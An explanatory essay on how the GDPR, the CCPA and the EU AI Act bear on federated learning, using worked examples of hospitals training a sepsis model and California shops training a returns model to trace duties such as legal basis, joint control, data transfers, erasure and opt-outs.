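# Privacy law and federated learning: how far the GDPR and CCPA drive privacy-preserving data collaboration

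## Federated learning, the two laws and the two claims

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on several parties' records while each party keeps its own. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a server, which merges the results into a shared model. Researchers at Google named the method in 2016, with mobile phones in mind. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since used it too, some only in trials.

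The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) arrived over the same years. Writers on federated learning often credit these laws with pushing organisations towards it. This is plausible, because if a law makes it risky to move personal records, a method that leaves them where they are should look attractive. The view combines a claim about history with a claim about law, and most of the evidence for one has little bearing on the other.

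### How a round of training works

A machine-learning model can be treated here as a long list of numbers called weights. Training means showing the model examples and adjusting the weights to make its predictions more accurate. The usual way to train on data from several sources is to pool it. Each source sends a copy of its records to one operator, which then holds all the records and trains the model on them.

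In federated learning the model travels instead. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps. For a phone keyboard that predicts the next word, they would go like this:

1. The server picks some clients (the participants that hold data), for instance phones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Those phones download the current weights and a small training program.
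3. Each phone trains the model on what its owner has typed, and so arrives at slightly different weights.
4. The phones send these results, their model updates, to the server, which combines them.
5. The server uses the combined result to revise the shared model, and the next round begins.

The combining step is usually a weighted average. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the paper that introduced the term, called their version federated averaging. If client k has n_k records, all the clients in the round have n records between them, and client k's local training ends at the weight w_k, then

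new weight = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k, summed over the clients.

Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 records, and their local training leaves one of the model's weights at 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 respectively. There are 1,000 records in all, so the new weight is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. This is lower than the plain average of about 1.17 because the client with the most data counts most. The server repeats the calculation for every weight in the model. A next-word model that McMahan and colleagues tested had just under five million weights.

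Clients can also send the changes in their weights instead of the finished weights. If all three clients started the round at 1.0, their changes are +1.0, 0 and −0.5, the weighted average of those is −0.2, and the server again gets 0.8. In the simplest variant, each client sends a gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as each weight changes, and the server takes one step using the averaged gradient. Federated averaging lets each client take many small steps before it sends an update, which greatly reduces traffic. On 10 million public social-media posts, grouped by author into more than 500,000 simulated clients, McMahan and colleagues needed 820 rounds to reach 10.5% accuracy with single gradients and 35 rounds with federated averaging.

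In every variant, the server receives something that a client computed from its own records. The 2.0 in the example depends on the contents of the first client's 100 records, and experimenters have recovered training data from real updates. So "the data never leave the device" is true of the raw records, but what the server receives can still reveal information from them.

*Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines federated learning in two parts. One part compares the federated model with the model that the same data owners would get by pooling their data. If the accuracies of the two models differ by less than some number δ, the federated system has "δ-accuracy loss". The other part requires that no owner "expose" its data to the others. Most of the legal trouble comes from this requirement, which is less precise than the first. A footnote in the paper allows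 that the definition of data security may differ from one scenario to the next.

### Phones and institutions, rows and columns

Federated learning works very differently depending on who the clients are. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are personal devices. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 devices in any one round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. The server generally has no fixed identifier for a given device, a device will probably take part only once in a training task, and 5% or more of the devices in a round can be expected to drop out. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them. They are nearly always online, the server can identify each one, and the same hospital or bank can take part round after round.

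The two settings also replace different data transfers. Without federated learning, a company training a model across its customers' phones would have uploaded their data to its own servers, while a group of hospitals training across silos would have sent patient records to one another or to a third party. A privacy law may treat these transfers differently, so an argument about one setting doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

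A second distinction is how the data are divided among clients. The combined data can be thought of as one large table, with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them. In horizontal federated learning, clients have different rows but the same columns. Yang and colleagues give the example of two regional banks, which record the same things about different customers. In vertical federated learning, clients have the same rows but different columns. For this, Yang and colleagues use the example of a bank and an online shop in the same city. Most residents are customers of both, but the bank records their income and credit rating, while the shop records what they browse and buy.

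Federated averaging fits the horizontal case because every client trains the same set of weights. The vertical case needs a different method, in which the parties work out which customers they share and then exchange intermediate results during training. Each party ends up with only the weights for its own columns, so the bank and the shop must also cooperate for every prediction. Cross-device training is horizontal, while cross-silo training can be either.

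Federated learning belongs to a family of privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), techniques that let people use data while exposing less about the individuals in it. Engineers often add one or more of the others to it:

- Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so that in the example above it could arrive at 0.8 without seeing any of the three local weights.
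- Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change an output, which engineers achieve by adding random noise, and whose strength they state with a number ε (smaller means more private).
- Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate an agreed result from their private inputs while learning nothing beyond that result; secure aggregation is a special case of it.
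- Homomorphic encryption allows calculation directly on encrypted data, without decrypting it first.
- Trusted hardware is a sealed-off part of a processor that keeps a running program's data hidden even from the machine's owner, and that can prove to an outsider which program is running.

Differential privacy limits what the finished output can reveal, while the other four hide the inputs and the intermediate computation. A model that has memorised someone's address will still contain it, however well the clients encrypted their updates.

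### The GDPR and the CCPA

The GDPR is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The EU adopted it on 27 April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It does not cover anonymous data, meaning data that nobody could tie to a person by means they were reasonably likely to use.

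The GDPR binds controllers, the parties that decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. Under Article 3, it covers the activities of an organisation's EU establishment, even if the organisation's computers are elsewhere. It also covers organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It applies to organisations of any size, including the charities, universities and public hospitals where much cross-silo federated learning takes place.

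Article 83 of the GDPR sets two ceilings for fines. Breaches of the basic principles, including data minimisation (processing only the data a stated purpose needs), can cost up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €400 million. Breaches of the duties on security and data protection by design carry a lower ceiling of €10 million or 2%.

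California's law, the CCPA, is younger and narrower than the GDPR. It began as the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018). The governor approved the bill on 28 June 2018, and it gave consumers rights from 1 January 2020. In November 2020 voters passed the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which amended the CCPA; the changes took effect on 1 January 2023.

The CCPA protects "personal information", which covers whatever identifies, relates to or could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or household. It lets Californians find out what a business holds about them and have it corrected or deleted, and they can tell the business to stop selling or sharing it. Since the CPRA the law has also included a rule of data minimisation. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it binds for-profit businesses that operate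 in California, decide how and why to use consumers' information, and meet at least one of three tests:

- gross annual revenue of $26.625 million or more
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more residents or households
- earning half or more of their revenue from selling or sharing such information

The CCPA generally doesn't apply to nonprofits or government agencies. It also excludes some kinds of data, including certain medical information and consumer credit reports, according to the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* page. The standard examples of cross-silo federated learning are hospitals training on scans and banks training on credit histories, so a fair part of the field has little to do with the CCPA.

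The penalties also work differently. The law firm Orrick (2024) reported that California's privacy regulator adjusts the amounts for inflation every two years. FMG Law's *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* lists the maximum since January 2025 as $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation is intentional or involves minors. These penalties are not tied to turnover, but they can add up. If an enforcer counted 100,000 consumers as 100,000 violations, the basic maximum would total about $266 million. Consumers can sue only over certain data breaches, for between $107 and $799 per person per incident.

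### Two claims in one sentence

Yang and colleagues state the popular view about as clearly as anyone. They describe data sitting in "isolated islands", point to the GDPR and similar laws as barriers to moving it, and present federated learning as a possible way to combine data in compliance with those laws. Their account contains both claims, that the law created a need and that federated learning meets it.

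The first claim is that the laws caused organisations to adopt federated learning. It is true to the extent that fewer would have adopted it without them. A rise in federated learning after 2018 isn't enough to support the claim, since nearly everything in machine learning rose in that period. Better evidence would be a record of organisations giving the law as their reason for choosing the method, ideally at the time and to someone other than a customer. Evidence that organisations bound by the law adopted federated learning faster than similar ones that weren't would be stronger still. California's exemptions and revenue threshold make this comparison possible in principle.

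Any such evidence also has to be weighed against many rival explanations. McMahan and colleagues wrote about data too large, as well as too sensitive, to upload. Avent and colleagues mention organisations that cannot share data because of confidentiality, which may have as much to do with competitors as with regulators. Yang and colleagues list industry competition and complicated administrative procedures among the barriers. Their legal examples include China's Cyber Security Law of 2017, and two of the four work at WeBank in Shenzhen, so even where a privacy law was an influence, it may not have been a European or Californian one.

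The second claim is that an organisation meets its legal duties under the GDPR or the CCPA by training with federated learning. Adoption figures can't show whether this is true, which depends on the wording of the duties, how courts and regulators interpret them, and what an attacker can in practice extract from an update or a finished model. The strong form of the claim is that federated learning is enough by itself, and the weak form is that it makes some of the duties easier to meet.

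Regulators have been receptive to the weak form and sceptical of the strong one. In its *Federated learning* guidance, the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, lists ways the method can help with compliance, such as reducing the personal information involved in training, and recommends adding other PETs. (The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.) The European Data Protection Supervisor states in a briefing (European Union, 2025) that organisations using decentralised training are still subject to data protection law and should not assume that the updates are anonymous. For example, a hospital that trains a model on patient records on its own premises is still processing those records and needs a legal basis for doing so.

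Researchers don't always distinguish between the two forms. In their survey *The Federation Strikes Back*, Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) describe federated learning as letting hospitals build better models "while complying with regulatory frameworks". They also report that, in a wide variety of settings, sending updates does not protect privacy. The two statements are consistent if the first refers only to well-defended systems, but a hospital manager skimming the survey might not read it that way.

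The first claim can be true even if the second is false, because organisations act on what they believe the law requires. For example, a bank's lawyers in 2019, worried about a fine of 4% of turnover, might have vetoed a shared database and approved federated training because they believed no personal data would leave the bank. If a regulator later decided that the model updates were personal data, the lawyers would have been wrong about the law, but the law would still have caused the adoption. Conversely, a phone company might choose federated learning to save bandwidth, without considering privacy law, and still comply with it.

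The two claims affect each other over time. If regulators keep repeating that federated learning leaves most of an organisation's duties in place, a bank considering it today has less legal reason to choose it. Evidence about why organisations adopted the method in 2019 may therefore be a poor guide to why they would adopt it now.

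## What the GDPR's duties ask of shared training

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data and has no article about machine learning. Article 4 defines processing to include storing, consulting and using records, as well as collecting and sharing them. Training a model locally on personal data is therefore processing, and the regulation's duties apply even if no record leaves the organization.

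To see how much each duty changes, suppose that hospitals in Lyon, Munich and Boston want a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Lyon has usable records of 20,000 patients, Munich 30,000 and Boston 50,000. They hire a company in Berlin to run the server. WIPO Magazine (2022) profiled a real company of this kind, the Berlin start-up Apheris, whose head of legal, Lucie Arntz, described sensitive data as "best kept local and under the control of the data controller".

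For Lyon and Munich, keeping the records where they are has roughly these effects:

| Duty | Effect of keeping the records local |
|---|---|
| Purpose limitation (Art. 5) | Easier for the records, unchanged for the model |
| Data minimisation (Art. 5) | Easier between the parties, unchanged inside each hospital |
| Storage limitation (Art. 5) | Slightly easier |
| Legal basis (Art. 6) | Still required, but easier to argue for |
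| Health data (Art. 9) | Still requires an exception |
| Erasure (Art. 17) | Harder once training has begun |
| Protection by design (Art. 25) | Easier |
| Joint controllers and processors (Arts. 26 and 28) | Unchanged, sometimes more complicated |
| Security (Art. 32) | Easier in some ways, harder in others |
| Impact assessment (Art. 35) | Still required, with more to assess |
| Transfers abroad (Arts. 44 to 49) | Much easier |

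Local storage doesn't fully discharge any of these duties. It comes closest with transfers abroad.

### Whether secure training is enough

Chik and Gamper (2024) make the best legal case for federated learning in *Can federated learning solve AI's data privacy problem?* They argue in the abstract that it can facilitate compliance with data protection law, and go further in the introduction to the published article, where they argue that it can ensure compliance.

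They argue that training a model on a patient's record doesn't reveal anything about that patient. Information about a person comes out only when somebody applies the model to a particular case. So training by itself does not infringe anyone's data protection rights, provided that the data are secure against use for other purposes. This point seldom matters in ordinary training, because the developer has to collect the data first and the law regulates collection. Federated learning involves no such collection, so whether the training complies with the GDPR would depend largely on whether the data are secure.

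This view, which would let Lyon's lawyers skip most of the table, is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's text. Article 6 makes processing lawful only if one of six legal bases applies, and it has no exemption for processing that is secure or reveals nothing. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 briefing, written with Spain's regulator, lists a valid legal basis, transparency and data minimisation alongside security as requirements for the local step. In an Open Data Institute blog post on privacy-enhancing technologies, Kollnig and Inverarity add that controllers must meet all of the GDPR's obligations and can't choose among them according to risk. This is a slight overstatement, since Articles 25 and 32 do tell controllers to take account of risk when deciding how much protection to provide. Controllers still need a legal basis whatever the risk.

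Chik and Gamper present their view as a possible interpretation of the GDPR, so the lack of settled law in their favour doesn't count against it. Their premise that training reveals nothing is weaker, because it is partly an empirical claim and attack experiments cast doubt on it. Their argument better supports the view that a legal basis should be easy to find, since a hospital has less to justify if training on a record exposes little about the patient.

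Truong, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion, that federated systems are "not naturally compliant" with the GDPR, because an attacker can extract personal information from the updates. They check the regulation's principles one at a time and find that a system with enough added protection can meet most of them. In their view, it still fails on fairness and transparency, because the provider can see neither the training data nor the individual updates and so can't explain or check what the model has learned.

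Truong and colleagues deny that federated learning complies with the GDPR by default, but on the local training step they are about as lenient as the paper that argues for compliance. Their scheme is designed with phones in mind. They treat the updates as the personal data, the phone's owner as the data subject, and the service provider as both controller and processor, and they leave the original records out of the analysis. That simplification is debatable for phones, and it doesn't fit Lyon, where a hospital is training on other people's medical records.

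### Purpose, minimisation and storage

Under Article 5, a controller may use personal data only for the purposes for which it collected them or for compatible ones. The hospitals collected their records to treat people, so building a sepsis model is a new use. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the controller has proper safeguards. For other new uses, Article 6(4) sets out a test whose factors include how closely the two purposes are linked and what safeguards exist.

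Bürgler (2025), in *Federated Learning: a Tangible Solution for GDPR Compliance?*, argues that federated learning improves a controller's chances of passing the test because, without a central database, nobody can combine Lyon's records with other data and use them for an unrelated purpose. This is true of the records, but the model can still be reused. Once Boston has a copy, it could let an insurer use the model to price policies, even though Lyon's records never left Lyon, and only a contract would prevent this.

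A dishonest participant or server can also misuse the training itself by adding a hidden second task, known as a backdoor, to the shared model. Truong and colleagues point out that secure aggregation hides the individual updates, which stops the server from noticing an unusual one. In 2020 they knew of no solution, and they counted the problem as an obstacle to full compliance with both purpose limitation and data minimisation.

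The sources disagree about data minimisation, mainly because they measure different things. Truong and colleagues call federated learning a "game-changer" because the server needs only the updates. The European Data Protection Supervisor agrees that it may help for that reason, but adds in a footnote that federated learning does not affect how much data each client trains on. Federated learning reduces the number of organisations that hold a copy of the data, but if the hospitals train the model on 60 columns of test results and vital signs, Lyon still has to show that it needs all 60 for all 20,000 patients.

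Federated learning might even increase the amount of data in use. Kollnig and Inverarity note that privacy-preserving technologies exist to allow more data sharing, and may encourage organisations to collect more data than they need. This could plausibly happen with the sepsis model, because federated averaging requires all three hospitals to have the same columns. If Boston measures something that Munich doesn't, Munich has a reason to start measuring it.

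Federated learning makes it a little easier to comply with storage limitation, the duty not to keep identifiable data for longer than necessary. There is no pooled database to delete, and the server can discard each update once it has added it to the total. Each hospital must still decide how long to keep the extract it prepared for training. The model may stay in use for years, and the duty applies to it too if it contains personal data.

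### Legal basis and health data

The hospitals in Lyon and Munich each need two permissions before the first round of training. The first is a legal basis under Article 6. A public hospital would probably rely on its public task, because public authorities can't use legitimate interest for their official tasks. A private hospital could argue legitimate interest, and Bürgler thinks federated training helps with the required balancing of interests.

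Either hospital could ask for consent instead. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests that federated learning makes consent easier to manage because the data stay where they are. Patients would still have to know what they were agreeing to, including the roles of Berlin and Boston. The choice is also hard to undo, since Bürgler reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, opposes switching to legitimate interest after consent fails or the patient withdraws it. A hospital that had another legal basis available may therefore regret asking for consent as a courtesy.

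The other permission comes from Article 9, which prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research. Federated learning doesn't change whether Lyon needs an exception, but it may help show that the safeguards are good enough for one.

The research exception rests on EU or national law, so the same training run can face different conditions in Lyon and Munich. A hospital in Lyon would look to the French regulator, the CNIL, which published a factsheet on developing and evaluating healthcare AI on 5 March 2026, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *AI in Healthcare in France*. The EDPB's draft guidelines of 2026 may offer some relief. They would let a controller obtain "broad consent" to future research within certain areas and, in certain cases, let several controllers rely on the same consent. One respondent to the consultation,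 CDM, asked the EDPB to make clear that sharing a consent doesn't automatically make organisations joint controllers. That clarification might not matter much for the three hospitals, which have other reasons to count as joint controllers.

### Who counts as a controller

Under Article 26, organisations that decide together why and how to process personal data are joint controllers. The hospitals chose the aim together and agreed on the columns and the method. CNIL's *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers* uses almost the same case, academic hospitals that share a federated learning protocol, as an example of joint control. This is guidance, not law, and CNIL's *Summary of contributions* (2024) confirms that controllers may depart from the regulator's recommendations if they can justify doing so.

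Boston could be a controller of training in Lyon even though it will never see a Lyon record, because EU case law does not require a controller to have access to the data. Kollnig and Inverarity cite a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice to this effect, and when they wrote they were waiting for another, about the advertising trade body IAB Europe. The court decided that case in March 2024, and held that an organisation that sets the rules for its members' processing can be a joint controller without direct access to the data. So federated learning's main selling point, that the partners can't see one another's records, does not prevent one partner from being a controller of another's training.

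Whether the Berlin company is a processor or a controller depends on what it does. If it runs the server on the hospitals' documented instructions, it is a processor and needs a contract with them under Article 28. If it also plans to sell the finished model, it has a purpose of its own and begins to look like a controller. The CNIL counts the type of data, the hardware and software, the duration and the recipients among the "essential means" that a controller decides. If the company brings its own platform and a list of the data columns it wants, it has already decided several of these.

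Joint controllers must agree who answers patients' requests and who informs them, and must make the essence of that arrangement available to the patients. Whatever they agree, a patient can exercise their rights against any of them, so a patient in Lyon can send a request to the controller in Munich. Under Article 82, each controller involved in unlawful processing can also be liable for all of the damage, and then has to recover the others' shares from them.

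Kollnig and Inverarity argue that when a model trains on users' phones, the technology company alone would most likely be the controller, because users don't decide why or how the model trains.

A European pilot study gives some evidence of what hospitals do in practice. *Technical insights and legal considerations for advancing federated learning in bioinformatics* (Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues, 2025) describes how the participants jointly analysed patient data using secure multiparty computation. The participants treated the exchanged gradients as pseudonymised data, which are still personal data. All the clients were joint controllers, signed agreements like those for a multicentre clinical trial, and obtained approval from their ethics committees. The legal conclusion was that a federated analysis needed the same level of data protection as ordinary data sharing.

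Malpetti and colleagues recommend much the same for other consortia "out of an abundance of caution", with a data-sharing agreement for everyone and a processing agreement for third parties with access to the infrastructure. They also think many published attacks rest on unrealistic assumptions, so their caution isn't due to alarm about leaks. This pilot would have disappointed a hospital that chose federated learning to reduce paperwork, though the method may have made the partners more willing to sign.

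### What crosses a border

Articles 44 to 49 restrict transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. The pooled version of the sepsis project would send 50,000 European medical records to a database in Boston. The federated version sends none of them, which is probably its largest advantage in the table.

What leaves the EU depends on where the server is. With the server in Berlin, Lyon's and Munich's separate updates stay in the EU, and Boston receives only the combined model after each round. If the server were in Boston, each European hospital's own update would leave the EU every round. An attacker can generally learn more from one hospital's update than from an average of three. Moving the server costs little, so a consortium worried about transfers should decide on its location first.

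*AI and federated learning*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says, "Only aggregated updates cross borders, minimizing exposure to transfer restrictions." "Minimizing" is accurate, but only some designs aggregate updates before they cross borders. Aggregating just three updates also gives little protection. Boston can subtract its own update, which makes up half of the weighted average, to get the weighted mixture of Lyon's and Munich's. If Munich cooperated, Boston could work out Lyon's update exactly. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, since the subtraction needs only the total.

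If neither the updates nor the combined model are personal data, the transfer rules don't apply and the matter ends there. If they are, the hospitals need one of the GDPR's routes for lawful transfer:

- a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately (the Commission's 2023 decision on the United States was limited to organisations that joined a certification scheme, and Boston may not have joined)
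- safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, together with a check that American law doesn't undermine them
- an exception for specific situations, such as a patient's explicit consent, which is a poor fit for a model that crosses the border hundreds of times

If an engineer in Boston logs in to Lyon's system to fix a faulty column and can see patients' records while doing it, that access falls under the same rules as any other transfer. Boston's training on its own patients is probably outside the GDPR, because the hospital has no EU establishment and treats people in Massachusetts. But the Berlin company has an EU establishment, and Article 3 covers its activities whoever the patients are. If Boston's updates are personal data, the GDPR therefore applies to them when they reach Berlin.

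### Design, security and impact assessments

Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start, taking account of the state of the art, the cost and the risks. It doesn't name federated learning, but Bürgler calls the method "data protection by design" in action. A hospital that considered a pooled database but chose federated training can point to that choice as evidence of compliance. This is one of the more believable ways in which the GDPR could have encouraged adoption.

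Using federated learning doesn't by itself settle whether an organisation has met its GDPR duties. The ICO suggests adding protections such as a form of homomorphic encryption in which the server can decrypt the combined model only after enough clients have contributed. It also suggests differential privacy, to hide whether a given person's information was used in training.

One security benefit under Article 32 is that, with no central store, a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data. An attacker who breaches Munich's systems gets the 30,000 records Munich already held, not all 100,000. Bürgler's further claim that federated learning eliminates the interception of data in transit can only be true of the raw records, because the updates still travel. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that an attacker could analyse these updates in transit, on the client's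 machine or at the server.

Federated learning also gives an attacker four organisations to target, and the weakest can put the others at risk. A compromised hospital could feed false records into its training, or alter its update directly, and so damage a model that doctors at all three hospitals rely on. The usual defence is to check each update for anomalies. Article 32 requires organisations to protect both confidentiality and integrity, but secure aggregation protects confidentiality by hiding individual updates, which makes these checks harder.

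Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people. It mentions new technologies and lists large-scale use of health data as one case. Training on tens of thousands of patients' records would probably count as large-scale use, wherever the records are stored. The European Data Protection Supervisor expects federated learning to help a controller show that its processing is proportionate. But federated learning also adds to the assessment, which must cover the local models that the hospitals send as well as the final one.

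Truong and colleagues doubt that such an assessment can be very thorough. Neither the provider nor the regulator can easily see what a neural network has learned, and secure aggregation prevents a regulator from inspecting an individual client's update. The provider can supply little beyond documents describing its protections. Some of these limits apply more to phones than to hospitals. A regulator can visit Lyon, ask for the training extract and rerun the local step, but doing this for a million phones is impractical.

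### When a patient asks for erasure

Suppose a woman consented to the use of her record in Lyon's training set. A month after the model goes into service, she withdraws her consent and asks the hospital to erase her data.

When a patient withdraws consent, some of the Lyon hospital's duties have little to do with federated learning. The hospital can probably keep her medical record, because Article 17 exempts data that a controller must hold under a legal obligation, and hospitals generally have to keep treatment records for years. It should remove her data from the training extract and leave her out of future rounds. Malpetti and colleagues mention procedures of this kind for future analyses. Training done before she withdrew remains lawful, because withdrawal under Article 7 isn't retroactive.

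Her record is hardest to remove from the finished model. Suppose one weight started at 1.0 and Lyon's first round of training moved it to 2.0, but would have moved it only to 1.9 without her record (the effect is exaggerated to keep the numbers readable). Lyon holds 20% of all the records, so her record raised the shared weight by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Munich and Boston began the second round from that higher weight, so their updates changed slightly too. By the end, every hospital's contribution contains a trace of her record, and subtracting Lyon's last update would not remove it.

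If a patient in Lyon withdraws, the exact way to remove her record's influence from the model is to retrain without it, starting from the round in which it was first used. Munich and Boston would then have to repeat their work too. Hogan Lovells writes that a withdrawal affects only the local site, which is correct for the record itself, but removing its influence from the model also affects the other sites.

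Developers who train on pooled data face the same problem, but they have more ways around it. Researchers have worked on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove a record's influence without full retraining. As Bürgler explains, the usual techniques need either the training data or a full history of the training with a snapshot of each client's contribution, and federated learning is designed so that no central party has either. Research on federated unlearning has therefore concentrated on removing whole clients. Here that would mean discarding everything the model learned from 20,000 people to remove the influence of one. The company could keep every update for later unlearning, but it would then be storing potentially personal data for years, which the storage limitation principle is meant to prevent.

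Whether the hospitals must do any of this depends on whether the model still contains personal data about her. Truong and colleagues argue that the rights of erasure, access, rectification and objection need not be implemented in federated learning, because the server sees only protected aggregates and the final model is "wholly anonymised". The European Data Protection Supervisor doesn't accept that premise. It warns in its briefing that part of the training data might be extracted from a finished model, and calls for a case-by-case assessment. A hospital that has added differential privacy and tested the model against attacks would have a much stronger case for anonymity than one that relies only on having used federated learning.

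Even if the model does contain her data, Lyon may also have a defence under Article 17, which makes an exception for research where erasure would be likely to make its aims impossible to achieve or seriously impair them. Having to retrain across two continents might qualify while the project is still research, but the argument would be weaker once the company is selling the model.

The right of access under Article 15 does become easier to honour. If a patient asks the Lyon hospital where her data are and how it has used them, the answer is shorter when her record has never left the hospital. Bürgler makes this point, and it probably holds for most cross-silo projects.

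### Data quality under the AI Act

The clearest official endorsement of federated learning is in recital 69 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which mentions technology that allows "algorithms to be brought to the data" as a way of protecting privacy. Recitals explain a law but don't create duties. The Act's articles do create duties for high-risk systems, and these make federated learning harder to use. According to Bürgler, the high-risk category includes most of the applications that stand to benefit from federated learning, including those in healthcare. The duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

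Article 10 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its training data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and to take steps against them. With a pooled database, an analyst could compare the three hospitals' records. She might notice that Munich's doctors record the onset of sepsis several hours later than Boston's, so the model is learning two different definitions. In federated training, nobody can make that comparison. Bürgler points out that Article 10 doesn't account for this, and that it is unclear whether indirect checks are enough.

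According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the server can check clients' data by asking each client for statistics about it, or by testing whether adding a client's update improves the shared model. It can also measure how far each client's training moves the weights, though researchers disagree on whether a large movement is a good or bad sign. Bürgler describes two methods aimed at bias. "Agnostic federated learning" trains the model to do as well as possible for the worst-served mixture of clients, which limits the harm from skewed data without correcting the data. PrivFairFL uses secure multiparty computation and added noise to measure how well the model performs for different groups of people without exposing individuals, but it can only help with groups that the hospitals record.

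Olivier Humbert, head of nuclear medicine at a cancer centre in Nice, told DirectIndustry e-Magazine (2023) that quality control in a federated project is very clean because medical staff who know the data check it. Local staff will indeed spot a mislabelled scan sooner than an outside analyst would, but they are less likely to notice that their whole site does something differently from the others, and a merged model can hide that sort of bias.

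Stronger privacy protection makes it harder to comply with the AI Act. Articles 15 and 17 require accuracy, robustness and quality management, which in practice means testing the model during training. If the server tests the model after each round, the clients have to wait, and Bürgler cites an estimate that this idle time accounts for about 31% of total power use. If the updates are under homomorphic encryption, the server can't test the model at all, so the clients have to do it. The provider then has to trust the clients, though it remains responsible for the result.

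In *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union*, Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues (2024) observe that the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's joint controllers and makes one provider responsible for the whole system. They argue that in federated learning this has to be the server's operator, even though the clients control the data that Article 10 covers. They cite the 2021 draft, but the final Act also centres on a provider, defined as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. In the sepsis project, that would be the Berlin company if it sells the model under its own brand.

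Complying with Article 10 of the AI Act could also change the company's role under the GDPR. The company would have to tell the hospitals which records to use, how to clean them and what to report. The more it decides how the hospitals process personal data, the harder it is to call it a mere processor. Woisetschläger and colleagues think the roles could even reverse, with the company as controller and the hospitals as its processors. That seems unlikely for Lyon, which wants a sepsis model for its own wards and would train it on its own patients' records. Joint control by all four parties is a more natural reading.

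They mainly propose contracts that require clients to report enough for the operator to comply with both laws, with cryptographic checks where trust is insufficient. They expect this to work better between institutions than across phones, since a hospital already keeps careful records and can take on part of the responsibility. Bürgler would like regulators to interpret the AI Act flexibly for federated systems or, failing that, to apply separate rules. Chik and Gamper also favour a dedicated regime, with licences, if policymakers want the method to spread. Although they are the most optimistic of these writers about compliance, they doubt that organisations will commonly adopt federated learning while its legal position is unclear.

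## What California's law asks of shared training

The GDPR requires a controller to have a legal basis before it trains on personal data, whereas the CCPA generally lets a business collect and use personal information once it has given notice, provided the use is proportionate. The business takes on heavier duties when it passes the information to another company, a step that federated learning avoids.

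Most of what follows depends on the statute's definitions, which the California Legislature restated in full in an amending act, *AB-1008 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024). The detail is in the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), the state's privacy regulator, which now also calls itself CalPrivacy.

### Sales, sharing and the opt-out

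Suppose three online shops in California, all large enough for the CCPA to apply, want to train a model that predicts which orders customers will return. If they swap customer records to train it, the exchange probably counts as a sale. Under the statute, a business sells data when it discloses it to a third party for money "or other valuable consideration", and the records each shop receives are valuable.

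Under California's law, "sharing" means passing personal information to a third party for cross-context behavioural advertising, which targets people based on what they did on other companies' sites and services. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word, but it includes passing on information without payment.

Selling and sharing are legal, but each shop must let customers opt out and must sign a contract that limits what the recipients do with the data. If the clothes shop has 200,000 customers and 10% have opted out, it can send the other shops 180,000 records. With federated learning it could train on all 200,000, because the opt-out covers sales and sharing but not the shop's own use. That advantage disappears if the model update is personal information, since sending it in exchange for a better model could also be a sale.

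An extra 20,000 records may not improve the model much, so this is a fairly weak reason to take on a more complicated system. It could become stronger from 1 January 2027, when, according to CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025*, browsers must offer users a signal that tells websites they are opting out.

A company that trains on its own customers' phones has no second company to sell data to, so any legal advantage must come from elsewhere. Many of the CCPA's duties apply to information that a business "collects", which includes obtaining, receiving or accessing it by any means. If what people type never leaves their phones, the company can argue that it never collected the text. But its training program arguably accesses the text on the phone. The definition could support either reading, and if the company is right, it benefits more than the three shops do.

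### Hiring someone to pool the records

The shops could avoid a sale by hiring an analytics firm as their "service provider", since a service provider isn't a third party. The contract must then bar the firm from combining personal information from one shop with information from other sources, unless the law or the regulations expressly permit it. This restriction is probably the clearest reason under the CCPA for companies to prefer federated learning to a pooled database.

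The exceptions are wide, however. A service provider may use a client's data internally to build or improve the service it provides to that client, as long as it doesn't use the data to perform services for someone else. In one of the CPPA's examples, an email marketing firm may study how a client's customers respond to messages and offer the improved service to everyone, but it can't use that client's mailing list to send another client's emails.

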